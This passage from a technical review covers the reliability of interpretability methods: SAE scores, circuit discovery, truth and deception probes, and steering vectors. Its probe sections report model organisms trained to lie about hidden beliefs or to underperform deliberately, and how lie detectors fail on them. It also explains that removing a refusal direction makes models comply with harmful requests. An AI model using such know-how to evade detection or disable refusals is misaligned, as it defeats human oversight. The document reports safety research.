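sae-probes can't replace all the other scores. It uses only the encoder, and an SAE with a shuffled decoder got the same result of 0.881 as the intact one. It would be a poor guide for anyone who wants to add a feature's direction to a model. RAVEL does respond to the decoder and has little noise, but it is also the score on which the soft-frozen baseline matched a trained SAE.

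### Are the gaps between trained and partly random SAEs real?

Chanin's thresholds can help judge the small gaps that Korznikov and colleagues reported. The two studies used the same layer of the same language model, and SAEs with similar numbers of features. The last column below gives a second threshold, $2.776\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/3}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are standard deviations of Korznikov's own results over three seeds.

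| Score | Trained SAE minus best baseline | Threshold from Chanin's reruns | Threshold from Korznikov's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.03 | 0.016 | Single run only |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | −0.01 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

By Chanin's thresholds, the trained SAE is more interpretable and the probing result is a near tie. The baseline scores 0.01 higher on causal editing, which counts as slightly better by those thresholds but is too small to show that it beats trained SAEs in general. The thresholds cover only noise in the test, because Chanin reran it on one fixed SAE. Korznikov's standard deviation for causal editing was 0.049 for the trained SAE, about 50 times Chanin's, presumably because the seeds also changed how the SAE was trained, and a general claim has to allow for that variation.

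The interpretability gap is also less certain than it looks. Chanin's threshold is for a test that samples 1,000 features, but Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200. With a fifth as many features, the noise should be about $\sqrt5$ times as large, which would raise the threshold to 0.035, just above the gap. Korznikov and colleagues also used a different kind of SAE, different training text and possibly a different language model as judge.

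The choice of baseline has the opposite effect. The headline comparison uses the best-performing baseline for each score, which makes the baselines look closer to the trained SAE than they would if a single baseline had been chosen beforehand.

These results don't show that trained and partly random SAEs are equally good. Three seeds are too few to detect a probing difference of less than about 0.05. If the gap and the spread stayed the same, six training runs of each kind would be enough to establish the difference in sparse probing, at about 12 hours on one GPU per run. Establishing the difference in causal editing would take more than 200 runs of each kind.

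## How analytic choices change the circuit that is found

Two analyses of the same network can find different circuits because the analysts chose different settings, even if every setting comes from published work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports thousands of such analyses of one task in GPT-2 small. In 73% of pairs, the two circuits led to different statements about how the network performs the task. Much of that disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but some remained between circuits of equal size.

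### Finding a circuit for one task

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small reads a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. In 2023, Wang and colleagues manually found a circuit for this task that includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass this information on, and the "name mover" heads then raise the scores of the remaining names.

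To search for a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers, though Arora and colleagues used single neurons. An edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges. Researchers also need a measure $m$ of the behaviour. For IOI this is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

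Next they write a corrupted prompt with the same structure but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They then rerun the original prompt, but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt. If $m$ falls sharply, the edge matters. Replacing a value to delete information is a form of ablation. Other forms set the value to zero or to its average over many prompts.

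Testing each edge in this way takes about 32,000 runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

$$s_e\approx(a'_e-a_e)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e},$$

where $a_e$ is the edge's value on the original prompt and $a'_e$ its value on the corrupted one. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. The analyst then keeps the edges that score above a threshold.

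*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ACDC algorithm. ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes an edge if doing so moves the model's predictions away from the original ones by less than a threshold $\tau$, so a higher $\tau$ leaves a smaller circuit.

Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness, the extent to which it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as $100\times m(C)/m(M)$, where $m(C)$ is the circuit's score and $m(M)$ is the whole model's, and their circuit scored 87%. Arora and colleagues used a version that also subtracts the score of a fully ablated model, so a preference that survives without the circuit doesn't count towards the circuit's score.

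### Scoring edges against a human reference

Conmy and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm finds the same edges as earlier researchers. If $R$ is the reference circuit,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|C\cap R|}{|C|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|C\cap R|}{|R|}.$$

In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC selected 68 edges for this task, all of which belonged to the 262-edge reference circuit, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 26%.

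Both numbers depend on the threshold, so Conmy and colleagues summarised performance across all thresholds by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of reference edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is about what guessing would give. The area can be high even when precision is poor, because reference edges are rare. The IOI reference has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total. An algorithm that finds 80% of them and wrongly includes only 3% of the rest returns about 830 correct edges and 930 wrong ones, so its precision is 47%.

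The table gives the areas for IOI. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and head importance scoring ranks components by gradients.

| Ablation | Quantity the algorithm optimises | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | Match to the model's predictions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Corrupted prompt | Logit difference | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
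| Zero | Match to the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Zero | Logit difference | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

ACDC is the best of the three only with the settings in the first row. Conmy and colleagues recommend those settings and say the algorithm is sensitive to such choices.

A reference circuit is also a hypothesis, formed with the tools available at the time. Wang and colleagues described connections between groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues turned each connection into edges between every head in one group and every head in the other, and they acknowledge that their references probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, ACDC selected a head that was missing from the circuit the original researchers first tested. They later added the head because it improved performance, but it would have counted as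 an error if ACDC had been scored against their first circuit.

### Networks with a known circuit

One way around this is to build a network whose circuit is known in advance, using a tool such as Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Even then, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a program that calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x".

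One edge in this network carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in the original and corrupted inputs, so swapping in the edge's corrupted value changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the edge has to be included. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference for three algorithms that swap in corrupted values, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit defined by swapping as the reference, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

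Tracr networks are also unrealistic, since most of their weights are zero. For InterpBench, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained 86 more natural transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to particular components and rewarded the network for three things:

- It gives the right output.
- If the researchers replace the value of an assigned component with its value from another input, the output changes just as the algorithm's would.
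- If they do the same to an unassigned component, the output stays the same.

An earlier training method lacked the last requirement, and Gupta and colleagues found that it let unassigned components influence the output.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC recovered the known edges best, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Edge-level subnetwork probing came close behind, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing ($p\approx0.0004$), whereas comparisons using the human references had been inconclusive about these two methods.

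The ranking may partly reflect how the team built the networks. Training them to near perfection left very small gradients, which would weaken gradient-based methods, though EAP-IG still worked. Zero ablation also showed some effects from components outside the supposed circuits. Each network is tiny and runs only one algorithm, whereas many behaviours share the same components in a language model.

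### Faithful circuits and correct circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, separated two meanings of faithfulness. Some researchers want the parts that help a model do a task, while others want every part that affects it, including those that push towards the wrong answer. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, with 1 meaning a match to the full model. The two scores are

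$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A circuit with $f=1.5$ prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does. This raises CPR, where higher is better, but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD, where 0 is best. Both scores cover many circuit sizes, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The team also trained a small network with a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method ranked its edges.

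| Method | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | ROC area on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Testing each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Exact testing produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but, in a different network, ranked the known edges worse than random scores did. Information flow routes, which compare components' inputs and outputs without intervening on them, had the opposite pattern. These results show that a method's success on one test is a poor guide to its success on the other. Because the tests used different networks, the results don't prove that a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small has the wrong edges.

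Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results of exact testing. They ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow, and it tests edges one at a time. If two edges carry the same information, removing only one has little effect, just as hiding only a dog's ears may not change an image classifier's answer.

Across all tasks, EAP-IG with steps between inputs did best on average, and most methods clearly beat random circuits. Later entries improved on it in some cases. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team recalculated edge scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign. Combined with two other changes to edge selection, this method achieved some of the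 best CMD scores. However, on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's score of about 0.14.

### The same circuit with a different ablation

MIB sets one ablation for everyone, but individual papers choose their own. Miller and colleagues list six choices in a faithfulness test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the positions in the text, whether to delete or restore information, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

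They then re-measured the IOI circuit that had scored 87%. Wang and colleagues had described it in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges at the specified positions, which fits the description better, raised the median score to well over 100%. Scores were generally lower when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when ablation covered every position instead of only the specified ones.

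A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives $5/5=100\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts. A few were tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logits for the two names were nearly equal. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

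In tests of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, the replacement value matters because it sets the baseline accuracy. If the researchers replace every activation with an average, the model is right about a third of the time, the level of chance. If they use values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it is right 0% of the time, because those values point to a wrong answer.

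Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation tests only how GPT-2 small chooses between names, because it leaves in place the mechanism that makes the model expect a name at all. Zero ablation tests that mechanism too. Two different scores for the same circuit can therefore both be right, but comparing scores from papers that used different ablations is misleading.

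### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if researchers agreed on a test, more than one circuit could pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as sets of logic gates, which gives more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

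Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. The number of explanations grew with network size and fell when networks were trained on several tasks at once. Language models learn many tasks, so the XOR result might not carry over to them, but the paper argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, but the variation between analyses is easier to measure. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B with resampled prompts, rewordings and different settings. The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes. Faster approximations added some of the noise, but on IOI even the exact effect of an edge varied greatly from prompt to prompt. An edge's average effect can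 therefore fall above the threshold for inclusion in one sample of prompts and below it in the next.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale varied seven choices together, took every option from published code, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The study used the IOI task in GPT-2 small and software released by Miller and colleagues. The last column of the table below shows how often two analyses still disagree when they share the option in that row.

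| Choice | Options | Pairs with different statements if this choice is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the ablations don't use corrupted prompts, so there are 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. Multiplying by the number of options for each of the other choices gives $22\times6\times2\times5\times4\times3=15{,}840$ specifications. A seventh discovery objective crashed on the software's own standard task, and Mahale left it out instead of repairing it.

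The study asks whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

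Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit and a statement, and $F$ was 73.2%. The most common statement, 41% of the total, was that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers. The next most common, 28%, was that it was sparse and in the late layers. Mahale's most lenient standard for filing a statement required 80% of specifications to produce it.

More than half of the specifications gave no circuit because none satisfied the rule for choosing circuit size, which depended on the evaluation metric. The failure rate was only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, but 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. It was 63% for the match to the model's predictions and 68% for logit difference. The gap may exist because removing a few important edges can break a behaviour, while preserving it with only a few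 edges is much harder. Because the failure rates differed, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, so the 73.2% describes an unbalanced set.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Leaving size out of the statement reduces $F$ to 57.3%. Also restricting the comparison to circuits with the same number of edges reduces it to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale set in advance.

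That 27.1% is an average of very different cases. The surviving circuits have between 10 and 10,000 edges, and 89% of the same-size pairs consist of either two circuits with 10 edges or two with 10,000. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. Without them, about 45% of same-size pairs disagree when the statements mention size. At 1,000 edges, close to the size of the human IOI reference, the figure is 51%. The 27.1% therefore probably understates the disagreement at the sizes researchers would normally publish.

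### How much the circuits overlap

Mahale measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was 4%. If two circuits of 200 edges share $s$ edges,

$$\frac{s}{400-s}=0.04,\qquad s\approx15.$$

Each circuit has about 8% precision and 8% recall when the other is the reference. This overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 200 edges would share about one edge, but an analyst who had only one circuit could identify few of the edges in the other.

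The median similarity is less informative when circuits differ in size. If a 10,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge one, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1%, although the larger circuit's recall of the smaller is 100%. In 47% of the study's pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their similarity cannot exceed 4%, whichever edges they contain. The median therefore largely reflects the range of sizes. A median for circuits of equal size would be better evidence of whether analysts find different mechanisms.

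### Whether different circuits do the same job

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed, varied the statistics of the inputs, and found structurally different circuits that performed the same computation. They call these apparent differences phantom specialisation. The differences can arise because repeated runs select different edges, because several minimal circuits work equally well, or because the model has more than one pathway for the task. Coarse tests of faithfulness can hide the problem. Circuit accuracy differed by 0.22 to 0.85 between tests of whole source components and tests of individual edges.

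Mahale tested this explanation by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same IOI prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e$ was about 59.7%, so $\kappa$ was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

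This rules out the idea that all 7,561 circuits are versions of one mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that work well. A third of the circuits have only 10 edges, the smallest size, and were right on about 51% of prompts, close to guessing between two names. Two of these circuits can't be doing the same job, because neither does it. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts, and pairs of them agreed on 92%. Kappa was still below 0.05, so they tended to fail on different prompts, but someone interested in the 95% they get right could reasonably say that they do the same job. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the intermediate steps of accurate circuits, because two circuits can reach the same answers in different ways.

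The discovered circuits do carry information. Among pairs of equal-sized circuits, 27.5% of discovered pairs led to different statements, compared with 42.3% of random pairs. Discovered circuits disagreed less often than random ones at every size up to 200 edges. They disagreed more often at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edges, because a random set of that size touches nearly every component and so almost always gives the same statement. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, neither kind disagreed at all.

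These results all come from one model and one task. Larger models have more components and layers where a circuit could lie, and Mahale does not predict whether disagreement would rise or fall with model size. The study's plan includes a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, which Mahale had not yet run as of August 2026.

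## Probes and steering vectors on new inputs and new models

Probes and steering vectors are easier to re-test than circuits. Mahale needed thousands of runs to compare circuits for one task in one model, but a probe or steering vector is a single direction in a model's activations, and a few hundred examples are often enough to find one. Researchers have therefore tried them on dozens of models. Probes for truth and deception do very well on data like their training data and much worse on other data, sometimes worse than guessing. Steering vectors change behaviour in the intended direction on average but push many individual inputs the wrong way. Transfer between models works better, as long as researchers have the right kind of text for matching the two models.

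### How researchers make a probe or a steering vector

A linear probe turns an activation vector $h$ into a probability:

$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is high for examples labelled as having the property and low for the rest. A simpler recipe skips the training and sets $w$ to the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it.

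The same difference of averages can serve as a steering vector $v$. An experimenter steers the model by replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ removes the direction. In many chat models, for example, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones gives a refusal direction. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

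Researchers normally test a probe on examples held back from training, but a random split leaves the same coincidences in both sets. Suppose truth moves the activations by $+1$ or $-1$ along a direction $t$, and length does the same along a perpendicular direction $u$. If every true statement in the dataset is long and every false one is short, then $t$, $u$ and $t+u$ all classify both the training and held-back examples perfectly. On new data where length is unrelated to truth, their accuracies are 100%, 50% and 75% respectively, with ties broken at random. Training would favour $t+u$, because it separates the two classes most widely.

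Natarajan, Jain and colleagues recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that an early truth probe misclassified negated versions of its training statements when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

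$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution of giving both versions 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The team left a sixth model out of the average because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. They also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a probe could recover correct answers from a model even when the model's own answers were wrong.

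A year later, a Google team re-tested the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). They first proved that the training objective doesn't single out truth. Any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, defines a function $g$ that is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with $p^+=g$ and $p^-=1-g$ makes both terms of the objective zero, so it is as good a solution as a perfect truth probe.

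The proof shows only which probes the objective allows, so the team also ran experiments to see which ones training finds. With ordinary prompts about film reviews, CCS and two other unsupervised methods again scored well on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The team then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

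Real datasets may not contain such blatant distractions, so a third experiment used a subtler one. The prompt described Alice's general views but never gave her answer to the question. On articles about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

The original accuracy therefore held up, but not the explanation for it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons in which a much simpler method is 97–98% as effective as CCS. That method takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most, and it doesn't use the consistency conditions. CCS seems to find whatever stands out most in the activations, which in the original datasets was usually the right answer.

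### A deception probe and its threshold

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so later researchers looked for the intention to deceive. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published what others call the Apollo probe. To train it, they paired simple facts with a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They cut off the end of each fact, as in "The blue whale is the", so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

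In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that recall only by following the original code, which set the threshold differently from the original paper. The paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each response, then setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the 99th percentile of their scores. When they set the threshold as the paper describes, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

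Pooling tokens across responses gives long responses more weight. Suppose 980 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and 20 short ones have five tokens each, all scoring 1. Only 100 of the 98,100 tokens score 1, so the 99th percentile is 0, but a threshold just above 0 would flag 2% of the responses. Since the correction lowered recall, it must have raised the threshold, so the original recall probably came with a false alarm rate above 1%. The direction the probe had learned did not change. Even at a true rate of 1%, false alarms would outnumber correct detections if lies were rare.

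### Other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, was 0.689. When they instead trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A nearly perfect score on held-out data from one dataset therefore did not indicate how well a probe would do on another.

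They also trained 23 probes with more specific instructions, most of which described one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure.

| Dataset | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told to win a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
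| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The original probe did worse than guessing on lies about known facts because it tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. Reversing its output would have given 0.626.

The scores in the last column are optimistic because the team chose the best of the 23 probes for each dataset after seeing the results, and the best of 23 will usually beat a single alternative partly by luck. When they instead used a small validation set to choose one probe in advance, the average rose only to 0.721. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a user who knows which kind of deception to expect could pick a good probe beforehand.

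Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of training facts accounted for 2.5%. When the team repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the team varied each factor, and the team tried only three layers, but a one-sentence instruction is clearly a large part of what such a probe learns. The probes may also learn something broader than deception, since Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier tests in which such probes often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

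### Prompted lies and trained lies

In most tests of lie detectors, researchers tell a model to lie. The greater worry is a model that has learned to lie during training, and researchers imitate this with model organisms, which they deliberately train to have a hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both kinds of lie. The first is the Apollo probe. The second is their own probe, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" The third, from 2023, detects lies from a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked 50 unrelated questions after a possible lie. The fourth is a language model that reads the transcript, including the written reasoning.

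Prompted lies were easier to detect in newer models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The Apollo probe replicated fairly well, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, even though most of the models did not exist when the probe was published.

The team then built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some, for example, assumed that the user was a woman but denied doing so when asked. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics in English.

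| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUC fell only to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Much of the drop in balanced accuracy must come from the threshold, which the team had set using ordinary responses. A detector that flags 5% of lies and clears 99% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks them. Someone with a few labelled examples from the new setting could choose a better threshold, but an auditor looking for an unknown lie wouldn't have those examples.

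To test whether training a model to lie hides the lie from probes, Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in the system prompt of a model that had not been trained to lie. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already close to chance on this prompted version, so they failed on this kind of lie with or without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on it, so training probably caused that probe's decline.

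The labels in such tests are also uncertain. A model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it states, and a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may be repeating a trained response. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. In one part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which several detectors did badly, 34% of the labels on supposed lies conflicted with the results of an automated check. Some detectors may therefore have been marked wrong for not flagging statements that weren't lies, and some successes are equally doubtful.

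For their own model organisms, the researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested for the belief indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation that depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on the newer Qwen model acted on the belief in 78% of these indirect tests. The transcript reader scored 0.82 on the trained lies, well above the probes, but it had an advantage because the responses were selected for revealing reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning first, the transcript reader scored only 0.53, while the Apollo probe scored 0.84.

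### Steering on other prompts and other models

The first broad re-test of steering vectors was *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024). The effect varied greatly across inputs, and for some concepts much of it came from spurious biases. Vectors often still worked when the team changed the prompt, but for several concepts a reasonable change made them fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later research. Steering helps on average for many behaviours, but it has no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs, and it can't shift some behaviours at all. Strong steering can also make the text worse.

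A steering vector's average effect hides the prompts on which it has the opposite effect. If a vector raises the desired behaviour by 2 units on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 unit on the other 40%, the average gain is still 0.8 units. Braun et al. (2025) tested seven types of prompt for building vectors in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and found that every type had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite effect on single examples. No type was clearly best, although the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions.

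They also found that researchers can predict the problem before steering by measuring how similar the differences between paired activations are. A steering vector is the average of these differences, and it works better when they resemble one another. If the differences have equal length and an average cosine similarity of $c$ with one another, each has an average similarity of about $\sqrt c$ with the steering vector. When $c=0.64$, that is 0.8 and the vector represents most examples well, but when $c=0.04$, it is 0.2 and the vector is almost at right angles to a typical difference.

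*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The original papers had tried them on only a handful. DoLa adjusts a model's predictions by comparing its early and late layers, while function vectors and task vectors insert activations that represent a task, such as translation. The results varied widely. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. Tan and colleagues tested a different method, which adds a difference of averages, so these results don't carry over directly to their vectors, but the original papers on these three methods also tested too narrowly. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argues that most steering methods do well on datasets made for them, but that researchers often haven't tested them on common benchmarks.

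The refusal direction has replicated more reliably. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a refusal vector separately for each of 11 chat models, and ten of the vectors met their standard. The exception was in Mistral 7B, which refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. One of the ten successful models, Qwen2.5 72B, needed the vector at a different depth, because no strength produced a refusal at the usual one. A replication that fixed the usual depth in advance would have failed on that model.

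### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a direction found in one model could work in another without being rebuilt. Two models usually have activations of different lengths, so the researchers couldn't copy the direction across unchanged. Instead, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and applied that map to the direction. They used 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

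They measured recovery, the effect of the carried direction as a share of the effect of the second model's own:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result without either. Besides refusal, they carried a direction that picks out correct answers on two sets of questions, ARC and TruthfulQA, and a probe for favourable reviews.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Accuracy on reviews |
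|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

A negative figure means that answers chosen with the transferred direction were worse than those the model chose unaided. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. In the last row, the models' family and size made little difference. For example, a direction from a 1-billion-parameter model steered a 70-billion-parameter model at 101% of full strength.

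The failures have a simple mathematical cause. The team fitted the map by ridge regression, which keeps it from relying on directions with little data. If the prompts' activations have a total squared spread $s$ along some direction, the map shrinks that direction by the factor

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda},$$

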